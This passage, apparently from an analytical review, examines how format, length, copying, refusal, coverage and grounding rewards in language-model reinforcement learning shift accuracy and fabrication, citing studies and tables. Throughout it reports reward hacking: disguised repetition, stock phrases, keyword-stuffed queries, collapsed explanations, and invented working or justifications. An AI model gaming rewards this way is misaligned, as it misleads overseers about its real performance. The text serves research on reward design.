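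A score that mislabels a test set makes the research result misleading. Using the same score as a reward would also change the model, pushing it towards one-word replies here. With a full-sentence reference, it would push the model to copy the reference's wording, even if the numbers are wrong.

### Correlation before training and after it

A metric that is insensitive to a detail can still predict whether the detail is true if true details tend to appear in certain kinds of text. For instance, a long encyclopaedia article may have had more editors than a short one and so contain fewer errors per sentence. Someone who knew only the lengths could then guess better than chance which article to trust. The prediction is based on $u$, the rest of the text.

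The same route is open to training. Adding up over all possible $u$, the trained model's accuracy at the end point is

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_u \pi^*(u)\,p_0(T\mid u).$$

A reward that doesn't depend on whether a text is true can't change how often the model is right within each kind of text, but it can change how often the model writes each kind. It can therefore raise accuracy by making the model write more of the kinds it already often got right.

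Suppose a model answers half of its arithmetic problems in one line, with 30% accuracy, and works through the other half in steps, with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 45%. A reward for writing in steps can raise that to 60%, even though it doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. It can't raise accuracy further, because the accuracy within each form doesn't change.

The gain also depends on the numbered steps being genuine working. Suppose a third form of answer restates the question in numbered lines and then guesses, with 10% accuracy. If the starting model rarely writes this way, numbered lines will correlate strongly with correct answers in its output. If all numbered answers earn the same reward, the third form will stay rare compared with genuine working. But if the reward grows with the number of lines, it favours the third form, because a model can keep restating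 a question long after a real calculation would have ended. A correlation in the starting model's output is therefore weak evidence about the output after training, which may consist largely of texts that were rare before.

### Format and length in place of correct answers

The strongest evidence for surface rewards comes from mathematics. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on mathematics problems with a reward function that had no access to the correct answers. They used GRPO with eight outputs per problem. The format part of the reward is 1 if the output puts any valid mathematical expression, even a wrong answer, in the box for the final answer, and 0 otherwise.

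The length part depends on $x$, the length of the output as a share of the maximum, and on a turning point $p$:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x\le p,\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x>p.\end{cases}$$

With the default $p=0.5$, this reward rises from 0 for an empty output to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. An output with the wrong format can't receive a positive total, whatever its length.

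The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, for four of the six models.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on mathematics | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

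The 3.8-point lead on the first row is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from two problems. One of the benchmarks, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 problems, and the model trained on format and length solved ten of them, while the model trained on correct answers solved eight. On the other three rows, training on correct answers did better, but the reward for format and length came within about three points without checking whether the answer was right. If surface rewards could not improve accuracy, we would expect a larger gap.

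Formatting is probably part of the explanation. In a separate test on the MATH500 benchmark, 87.3% of the untrained 7B model's outputs had the right format and 61.7% had the right answer. Training on format alone raised these figures by similar amounts, to 96.3% and 70.1%. The model may already have been reaching some of the new correct answers but presenting them in a way the grading program couldn't read.

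The rest seems to come from ability the model already had. The untrained model solved 50.8% of MATH500 problems in a single attempt and 94.0% at least once in 64 attempts. After training with either kind of reward, it solved 94.4% at least once in 64 attempts. Xin and colleagues conclude that training brought out existing knowledge without adding any. In the notation above, $p_0(T\mid u)$ was already high for texts $u$ with a boxed answer and a moderate amount of working, and the reward made these texts more common.

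The shape of the length reward mattered a good deal. When Xin and colleagues tried a version from earlier work that adds the length to the reward for a correct answer, outputs grew so fast that by step 54 the length limit cut off 52.9% of them. Accuracy fell badly even though this reward checked the answers. Turning points from 0.4 to 0.8 all worked about equally well, but a turning point of 0.1 shortened the outputs until accuracy declined. There were also traces of padding, as in a sample output about two dog walkers where the model repeatedly says it will solve the problem step by step and then repeats the same equations. However, measured repetition fell sharply in the first 15 steps and stayed low.

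A much smaller experiment, with one random seed, had the opposite result. It used GRPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with 100 school arithmetic problems. The reward was 1 whenever the model wrapped its answer in the requested tags. Over 100 steps, the share of outputs with the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the fall came within the first 20 steps. A combined reward, weighted 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, improved both.

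A single seed can't show how often this happens. The same type of reward was followed by a large gain in one experiment and near-total failure in the other, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Model size alone is an unlikely cause, since a mathematics-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 13.9 points in Xin and colleagues' format-only run. Perhaps the small model's quickest route to perfect format was a kind of output in which it seldom got the sum right.

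### Would it work for factual writing?

In mathematics, the answer follows from the working. A model that writes out more steps has more chances to correct a mistake, and if every step is right, so is the result. But a birthday can't be derived from the rest of a biography. Three more paragraphs about someone's career won't help a model get the date right, and they leave room for more invented dates. So $p_0(T\mid u)$ varies greatly with $u$ in mathematics, and a reward based on form can use that variation to favor correct answers. For isolated facts, $p_0(T\mid u)$ may be nearly the same for every $u$.

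Some factual tasks are closer to mathematics than this. If the support model has the billing record, requiring it to quote the relevant line before stating the cause might well improve accuracy, because the cause can follow from the quoted line. But the quotation has to be real, and a format check that accepts any text in quotation marks would also accept an invented line.

Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly mathematics and that the method needs a base model with strong latent ability on the task. The closest they come to testing factual knowledge is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would score about 25%. The 7B model scored 24.2% before training, 25.8% after training on correct mathematics answers and 29.8% after training on a version of the format and length reward. The last score is a small improvement, and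 a model has little opportunity to fabricate when answering multiple-choice questions.

### What length and style rewards did to long texts

Developers who train a model to write essays or reports usually have no correct answer to compare its output with, so they train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of texts. The reward model may respond largely to length, although it reads the whole text and could in principle respond to truth. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the quality improvement achieved with preference-based reward models.

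Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used both kinds of reward at once. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of several thousand words, averaging the advantages from three rewards. The length reward is 1 inside a target range and falls off on either side:

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{L}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } L<L_{\text{lower}},\\[1.5ex] 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}}\le L\le L_{\text{upper}},\\[1ex] \dfrac{L_{\max}-L}{L_{\max}-L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } L>L_{\text{upper}}.\end{cases}$$

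A language model sets the target length range for each request. The writing reward comes from a preference model and is meant to encourage fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format reward checks the structure of the output and penalises repetition, because a model can otherwise reach the target length by writing near-identical paragraphs.

The trained model found ways around each part. It opened texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well. It repeated passages with small alterations, despite penalties on overlapping sentences and phrases. It also inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they served no purpose, because the writing reward slightly favoured them. Wu and colleagues say, without giving rates, that stronger checks greatly reduced the most common of these exploits but did not eliminate them.

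The disguised repetition resembles the "nearest unblocked strategy" in Yudkowsky's story. The penalty covered exact repetition, but the model's output included reworded repetition that it missed. This is weak evidence that the penalty caused the rewording, because there is no comparison run without the penalty. It isn't evidence of a shift toward fabrication, because a reworded paragraph is no more false than the original.

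It is unknown whether the model also fabricated more. Wu and colleagues state that the writing reward does not try to cover fine-grained factuality, and neither of the other rewards checks claims against a source. Their instructions for setting lengths include an example request for a complete academic paper on green cities, with a target of 6,000 to 10,000 words. A model without sources can fill that space with generalities, repetition or invented findings, and the length reward is the same for all three. Wu and colleagues also removed the drift penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the share of true details at its starting level.

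The evaluation would not have shown whether the model's output was true either. The judge compared responses head-to-head on five criteria: relevance and completeness, writing quality, creativity, specificity and detail, and tone. The fourth rewards concrete examples or detailed explanations, but no criterion covers whether they are true. An invented case study would count in the model's favour under the fourth criterion unless the judge recognised it as false. The model earned a higher rating on these criteria than any of the larger models it faced.

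### Keyword coverage without much content

A search engine shows more clearly how a bias toward matching words turns into an exploit. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries on a large short-video platform. Its reward comes from the platform's own relevance model, which scores the rewritten query against videos that users clicked and videos they ignored. The reward rises when the query scores higher on the clicked videos than on the ignored ones.

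The relevance model had a mild bias toward overlapping words. The clicked videos tended to cover a wider range of intentions than the ignored ones, so a query that mentioned several possible intentions matched more words in the clicked group and hardly any more in the ignored group. The rewriter learned to append hedging clauses that named one intention after another. Its outputs also hit the limit of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) more and more often, but the reward did not reflect this because it was calculated only from the truncated text. Every metric derived from the reward was improving, but separate monitoring of length and truncation revealed the problem.

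Wen and colleagues then added a penalty for long and truncated queries. To test it, they trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without, a comparison researchers seldom make. With the penalty, average query length fell from 27.56 to 22.89 tokens, and the share of queries that hit the limit fell from 0.82 to 0.38. The score on clicked videos, which doesn't include the penalty, rose from 0.374 to 0.394. A truncated 30-token query loses only about 3% of its reward, but the training method learns from the best and worst of 30 candidates for each query, so small differences in reward can change which candidates it learns from.

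This reward fix reduced the known exploit, with no sign of a new one in the metrics the team tracked. But a search query asserts very little, so the rewriter had almost no opportunity to replace padding with false statements. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen in a task where fabrication was possible.

The difficulty remains when a language model that reads for meaning replaces keyword matching. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write synthetic biology abstracts that researchers could share without exposing private data. Each prompt listed eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. A language model then extracted the same eight attributes from the output, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt.

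The model learned to write one-sentence summaries instead of abstracts. One was only a statement that the researchers tested experimentally whether a form of plasticity in fruit-fly larvae survives a change in memory formation, and it matched all eight attributes. A standard measure of similarity between the synthetic texts and real abstracts fell sharply. The similarity recovered when the model was also trained to imitate its own best full-length outputs, and most of the gain in matched attributes remained.

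Every synthetic abstract in this task reports an experiment that nobody performed, so fabrication isn't a fault here. But the reward would be just as easy to earn if accuracy mattered, because the result is not among the eight attributes. An abstract can have the right organism, method and research area and still report a false result.

### A triage model and a misleading score

*When my RL agent started writing about Star Wars*, Basha's first-hand account from a hackathon in April 2026, describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to resolve IT support tickets. One reward term was meant to encourage concise answers, but a coding mistake made it reward outputs over 400 characters as well as those under 200. The model began to write about the history of cinema, including what Basha calls a fairly accurate paragraph about George Lucas and his film studio. The length reward did not depend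 on relevance or truth, though the filler in this case was at least partly true.

Basha then simplified the task and replaced the reward with six separate terms. Over 200 training steps, the conciseness score rose from 0.246 to 0.940, and the calibration score (how well stated confidence matches correctness) rose from 0.528 to 0.977. ROUGE-L overlap with the correct fix rose only from 0.162 to 0.181. Because the task changed along with the reward, the difference between the model before and after the redesign is weak evidence of what the new reward did.

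According to Basha, the overlap score stayed low because reinforcement learning can't add knowledge that a small model lacks. That may be right, but the prompt included support articles, some of them the correct ones, so much of the necessary knowledge was available to copy. The bridge example suggests another explanation. A correct fix can score poorly on ROUGE-L if it is worded differently from the reference, and the reward for conciseness favoured short answers, which limits how many words they can share with a long reference. A score of 0.18 could therefore come from mostly wrong fixes or from mostly right ones in different words. The calibration score may not help either. If it used the overlap score to measure correctness, a model could do very well by always stating a confidence of about 0.18, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone would have to read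 the proposed fixes against the support articles to find out how many were right.

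## What happens when copying, brevity or declining stops paying?

In most of the cases so far, the exploit was some form of padding, which may itself contain false statements. A model can also earn reward easily by copying from its source, keeping its answer very short, or saying "I don't know". These outputs are rarely false, but developers discourage them because they are unhelpful. If a reward fix blocks one of them and false statements become more common, the additional false statements can't have been hidden in padding before the fix. These cases therefore offer the clearest test of whether a fix pushes a model toward fabrication.

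### Copying from the source

Copying sentences from the source rarely introduces errors into a summary, but rewording them can change their meaning. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) observed in *FEQA* that factual errors became more frequent as models reworded more. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduced copying within a single model, which is much closer to what a reward fix does.

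They used BART, a language model trained to summarise news. When BART writes a summary, a search procedure looks for the text to which the model gives the highest probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied that probability by a discount for every stretch of text that also appears in the article. For a copied stretch $f$ of $|f|$ words, the discount is

$$\lambda_h(|f|)=2^{-|f|^2/h^2},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the discount equals one half. With $h=4$, a copied four-word phrase halves the summary's score, and a copied eight-word phrase divides it by 16. Two separate four-word phrases divide it only by 4, so long copied passages suffer most. With $h=2$, a single four-word phrase already divides the score by 16.

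No reinforcement learning took place, but the discount has the same form as the best policy under a drift penalty. That policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and the discounts amount to setting

$$\frac{R(y)}{\beta}=-\ln 2\,\sum_{f}\frac{|f|^2}{h^2}.$$

So the search looks for the most likely summary under the policy that training with a penalty on copying would approach. The model and articles are the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty must cause any difference.

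Annotators then judged whether one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries agreed with the article. The table gives the results, in per cent, for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The rewording score is near 0 for a summary copied word for word and near 100 for one that shares almost no phrases with the article. ROUGE-L compares each summary with a human-written one.

| Treatment of copying | Rewording | Sentences that agree with the article | ROUGE-L |
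|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded ($h=2$) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 37.9 |
| No change | 17.6 | 91.2 | 41.0 |
| Penalised ($h=4$) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 41.5 |
| Penalised ($h=2$) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 39.3 |

The stronger penalty raised the share of sentences that disagreed with the article from 8.8% to 23.3%. ROUGE-L barely changed, and under the milder penalty it rose slightly while accuracy fell. On this dataset, people who compared the summaries for informativeness and coherence also preferred those produced under the milder penalty. A developer who relied on either measure would have concluded that the fix had worked.

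Agreement also fell on the other datasets, but by different amounts. For a model that summarised clusters of news articles, the strong penalty lowered it from 73.5% to 53.5%. For one trained on very short BBC summaries, it fell only from 45.3% to 40.7%, but that model already reworded so heavily that it had little copying to block. The training data also mattered. Dreyer and colleagues trained two models on the news clusters, one with inputs cut to 800 words and the other with inputs cut to 500. The reference summaries still mentioned facts from the missing text, so the second model was trained more to write things its input didn't support. At an equal level of rewording, it was less accurate than the first (64.4% against 68.9%), while the CNN and Daily Mail model reached 84.4%. How much a penalty on copying lowers accuracy therefore depends on what the model tends to write when it doesn't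 copy.

This is good evidence that blocking a dull but accurate output can produce more false statements. It is weaker evidence of fabrication, because the annotators' judgments don't separate inventions from misreadings. In one example, the article reports that a panda cub made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The most heavily reworded summary says that the cub was born on Wednesday in a live-streamed birth lasting five minutes. The summary took the day and the duration from the article, but the birth has no basis there.

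BART also wasn't trained with the penalty. A model trained for weeks with a penalty on copying might learn to reword more accurately, if the reward also favours accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues mention, but didn't test, a 2018 summariser by Kryściński and colleagues that was rewarded for novel wording during reinforcement learning.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (*Faithful or Extractive?*, 2021) investigated whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They sorted training examples into four groups by how many of the summary's words came from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each group. In a news headline task, the model trained on the most reworded group took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators judged 72% of its headlines faithful. For the model trained on the group with the most copying, these figures were 87% and 89%.

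But for almost every story, at least one of the four models wrote a faithful headline. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to pick the most reworded faithful headline, faithfulness reached 98% with only 64% of the words copied. An automatic selector that they trained on human labels lowered the copied share from ordinary BART's 76% to 65%, but raised faithfulness only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.2%. The models could therefore reword accurately, but picking out the accurate headlines required a measure of faithfulness, which a penalty on copying doesn't include.

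Ladhak and colleagues also found that two published methods for making summaries more faithful owed much of their success to extra copying. A model can apparently exploit a reward for faithfulness alone by copying, or a penalty on copying alone by rewording carelessly. Both studies used BART models, which are very small by current standards. Present models probably reword more accurately, so the percentages may differ for them even if the effect is in the same direction.

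### When a guess pays more than "I don't know"

Blocking refusals has a more predictable effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p-(1-p)k$$

from answering. This is greater than 0 when $p>k/(1+k)$. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty to $k=t/(1-t)$, which makes the threshold exactly $t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.

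If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold for answering is 0. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues show that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Benchmarks are tests rather than training rewards, but a training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else has the same threshold.

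A small extension covers a reward fix against refusals. Let "I don't know" earn $a$ instead of 0. Answering then pays when

$$p>\frac{a+k}{1+k}.$$

Suppose the ticket company gives 0.3 for a polite refusal and has a perfect fact-checker that gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The model does best by answering only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. The company finds that the model refuses too often and cuts the reward for refusing to 0. The model now does best by always answering. On questions where its chance of being right is below 30%, at least 70% of its answers will be wrong.

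The added errors occur because the model used to refuse the questions it was least likely to get right. They don't come from a weakness in the fact-checker, which catches every false answer here. This is a stronger prediction than the one from the four-answer example of padding, where removing the reward for filler raised true and false answers in proportion.

This assumes that the model's behaviour tracks its chance of being right, which training only approximates. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are refusals. The right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so training discourages each wrong guess as much as each refusal. But the advantages of the five attempts sum to +1.13, and those of the three refusals sum to −1.13. Training therefore strengthens any general tendency the model has to attempt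 an answer.

If the model never gets a question right, every answer to it earns 0, so the reward doesn't push the model toward or away from guessing. Any increase in guessing on such questions must carry over from training on questions where guesses sometimes succeed.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether it spreads. They trained four open-weight models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Every problem came with an instruction to put "I don't know." in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know."

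They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and 246 competition problems that people had confirmed to be unanswerable. OpenAI's o3-mini made the competition problems by altering solvable ones, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition vague.

In one of these problems, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers that includes 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of $35\tfrac{7}{17}$. The altered version omits the information that fixes where the set starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37. The number 18 appears nowhere in the problem, but a reader would easily miss that it was made up because the working that follows looks orderly.

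Standard training reduced refusals for all four models on all three sets. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it. Training removed most of the models' refusals, but their average refusal rates over the three sets were only between 0 and about 20% to begin with, so they already gave unfounded answers to most of the unanswerable questions.

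Shi and colleagues also trained each model with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. The table shows percentages for standard training before each arrow and for training with the replacements after it.

| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Refusals, altered competition problems | Accuracy, school arithmetic | Accuracy, 2023 competition |
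|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

For the three larger models, the change is too big for ignorance alone to explain. Both runs in each pair started from the same model and faced equally unanswerable questions, yet one mostly invented answers and the other mostly declined. Rewarding refusals affects fabrication, but the experiment didn't test a fix that blocks refusals, and it changed the training problems as well as the reward. A closer test would include the same unanswerable problems in both runs and reward refusals in only one.

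The size of the accuracy loss makes sense once we work out when a refusal pays under the mixed training. Let $u$ be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and let $s$ be its chance of solving the problem otherwise. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)s$, so refusing pays when

$$u>\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it does best by refusing only problems that it would solve less than about 11% of the time, which lowers its accuracy only slightly. With 1% unanswerable problems the cut-off drops to about 1%, and with 50% a model that can't tell them apart should refuse everything. The larger models refused most unanswerable problems and still solved most of the ones they could solve before, so they must have been able to tell the two apart fairly well.

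The results for other mixtures are broadly consistent with this. Replacing 1% of the problems barely increased refusals. Replacing half of them raised the refusal rate to 95% or more for several models, but Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to refuse mathematical problems until 30% of the problems were replaced. It may have sampled refusals too rarely for training to reinforce them.

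Some of the improvement in the table may be less impressive than it looks. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact reply "I don't know." as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing number in other words received no credit, and training on the replacement problems taught the model the expected phrase. They also checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations by hand and judged 87% successful, so some of the training rewarded refusals on flawed examples.

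The factual results don't establish that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, though Shi and colleagues interpret them as a sign of this because the training contained only mathematics. All five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, including the capital of France, would have scored 100% on the unanswerable ones.

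### Rewarding support or coverage

A short answer contains few claims that could be wrong, so a reward that only punishes errors favours brevity. Developers can counteract this by rewarding coverage, the share of the required points that an answer addresses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared the two kinds of reward for long answers. (This is a different group from the one that proposed the proxy compression hypothesis.)

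They used GRPO to train two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document. For each prompt, language models wrote a rubric of required and optional points. During training, a judge model marked each factual sentence as supported or not, and each rubric point as covered or missing.

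The grounding score $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence in the whole answer, and 0 otherwise. The coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t,\\[1.5ex] 0.8 & \text{if } r_c=r_t \text{ and } o_t=0,\\[0.5ex] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t \text{ and } o_t>0,\end{cases}$$

where the answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones. Optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones.

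Wang and colleagues combined these scores into five rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Grounding and general richness | $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1P$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |
| Grounding and coverage | $0.5G+0.5C$ |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1P$ |

Here $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one the untrained model wrote earlier. The judge's instructions are not to focus on factuality.

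The next table gives the results, averaged over four benchmarks and two judges. "Fully grounded" is the share of answers with $G=1$, and the last column gives the number of factual sentences per answer, supported or not.

| Model and reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
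| Grounding and general richness | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| **Llama 8B**, before training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Grounding and general richness | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
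| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

The grounding reward nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully grounded answers, from 0.214 to 0.412, but lowered coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. The coverage reward raised coverage to 0.546 and more than doubled the factual sentences, from 16 to 36, but the share of fully grounded answers fell to 0.097. Llama showed the same trade-off between grounding and coverage. The paper's results for individual benchmarks give Llama's figures for the first two rewards in the opposite order, so two rows may be swapped, but both rewards sharply reduced coverage either way.

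Qwen's average loss of coverage is partly misleading because about 70% of it comes from one benchmark, in which the model writes biographies from memory. Coverage there dropped from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, even the one for coverage, so brevity can't be the main reason. The grounding reward lowered coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 on the benchmark with supplied documents, but coverage rose slightly on the other two. The Llama model lost coverage on all four benchmarks.

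### More sentences or less reliable ones?

The fall in fully grounded answers doesn't necessarily mean that the coverage reward made each sentence less reliable. A single unsupported sentence makes $G$ equal to 0, so a longer answer is more likely to fail even if the error rate per sentence stays the same. If each of $n$ sentences is supported with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole answer passes with probability $q^n$. We can solve for $q$ to estimate the error rate per sentence, $1 - q$. The following table gives these estimates for Qwen on the benchmark with supplied documents, using the marks from one of the two judges, Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

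| Reward | Fully grounded | Factual sentences | Implied unsupported share | Implied unsupported sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.457 | 9.7 | 7.8% | 0.75 |
| Grounding only | 0.855 | 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.15 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.637 | 14.0 | 3.2% | 0.44 |
| Coverage only | 0.271 | 28.5 | 4.5% | 1.28 |

By this estimate, the model trained only for coverage made more unsupported statements per answer than the untrained model, but a smaller share of its statements lacked support. The estimate is rough, and probably too low for every row, because unsupported sentences tend to cluster in the same answers and answers vary in length. On biographies written with a source at hand, the estimated unsupported share rose from about 10% to 13% under the coverage reward by Gemini's marks, but fell from about 13% to 7% by the other judge's. Wang and colleagues report that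 support for individual claims changed much less during Qwen's training than full grounding or coverage did.

The share better indicates whether the reward made the model more likely to invent things, and it shows little sign of that here. Some of the unsupported sentences may also be true.

The study compares rewards across separate runs rather than testing one fix before and after. Every run began from the untrained model, and none switched to a coverage reward after the grounding reward had shortened the answers. The nearest equivalent is to compare the grounding-only runs with those that also rewarded coverage, which kept short answers from earning full marks. On Qwen, adding the coverage reward doubled the number of factual sentences and cut the share of fully grounded answers from 0.412 to 0.258, but the implied error rate per sentence in the last table stayed the same. On Llama, the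 number of factual sentences also doubled, and the share of fully grounded answers barely changed.

Brevity became an exploit in early runs of the Llama model with the grounding reward. Answers shrank sharply within a few steps, because very short answers rarely contain an unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues then gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short for a meaningful check, without sending it to the judge. Even with this penalty, the final model wrote 8.6 factual sentences, down from 19.4 before training, but more than twice as many of its answers were fully grounded. There are no figures from the early runs to compare with, but this outcome suggests that blocking the shortest answers needn't lead to fabrication when the reward still checks for support.

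The formula for the combined reward can still encourage invention. With five required points, covering one more adds 0.16 to $C$ and therefore 0.08 to the reward. Inventing a sentence to cover that point risks losing the 0.5 for grounding, so it raises the expected reward only if the judge would catch it less than 16% of the time. But once the judge has caught one unsupported sentence in an answer, $G$ is already 0, and further inventions carry no penalty. Subtracting something from the score for each unsupported sentence would avoid this.

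### Explanations that shrank to labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar collapse at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They trained models to read a policy and a piece of content, explain step by step whether the content broke the policy, and then give a true-or-false label. When the reward depended only on the label, explanations shrank over training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The models often wrote just an empty sentence or two before the label.

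Measured factual errors also fell, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to the shorter explanations. They found no underlying improvement in how well the explanations reflected the policy or the content.

They also compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. Models that went straight into reinforcement learning increasingly ignored their instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic explanations. Models that first imitated sample answers kept an orderly format but had more factual hallucinations. Under pressure to reach the right label, they justified it with plausible explanations that had no basis in the policy. The reward clearly favoured fabrication here, but this happened before any fix for length, so the fix can't have caused it.

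To stop the collapse, Liu and colleagues added three rewards to the one for the correct label: one for the required format, one for an explanation within a target length range, and one for reasoning that follows the policy, scored with a rubric. They weighted all four equally. The table shows the effect on one moderation task. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the policy, recall is the share of violations that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

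| Model | Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Label and format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | With length | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| | With length and rubric | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Label and format | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| | With length | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| | With length and rubric | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The length reward improved F1 for one model but not the other, and precision fell slightly for both. Adding the rubric raised precision and recall in both models. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with longer explanations helping only when their content is also checked.

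Liu and colleagues report that the explanations became more detailed after these changes. But their results for the new rewards measure only the labels, and a correct label can follow an invented explanation. Someone would have to repeat the factuality check on the new explanations, counting errors per statement, to find out whether the length reward brought back honest reasoning or just produced longer rationalisations.

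## Do rewards for coverage and citations produce invented content?

Many developers reward answers for covering certain points or citing sources, rather than penalizing padding or refusal. Empty text scores poorly under such a reward, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still write something that looks like a covered point or a source. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a reward for coverage alone led to more unsupported statements per answer, but there was little sign that individual statements had become less reliable. Studies of rubrics and citations test whether this result holds more widely.

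### What rubrics reward

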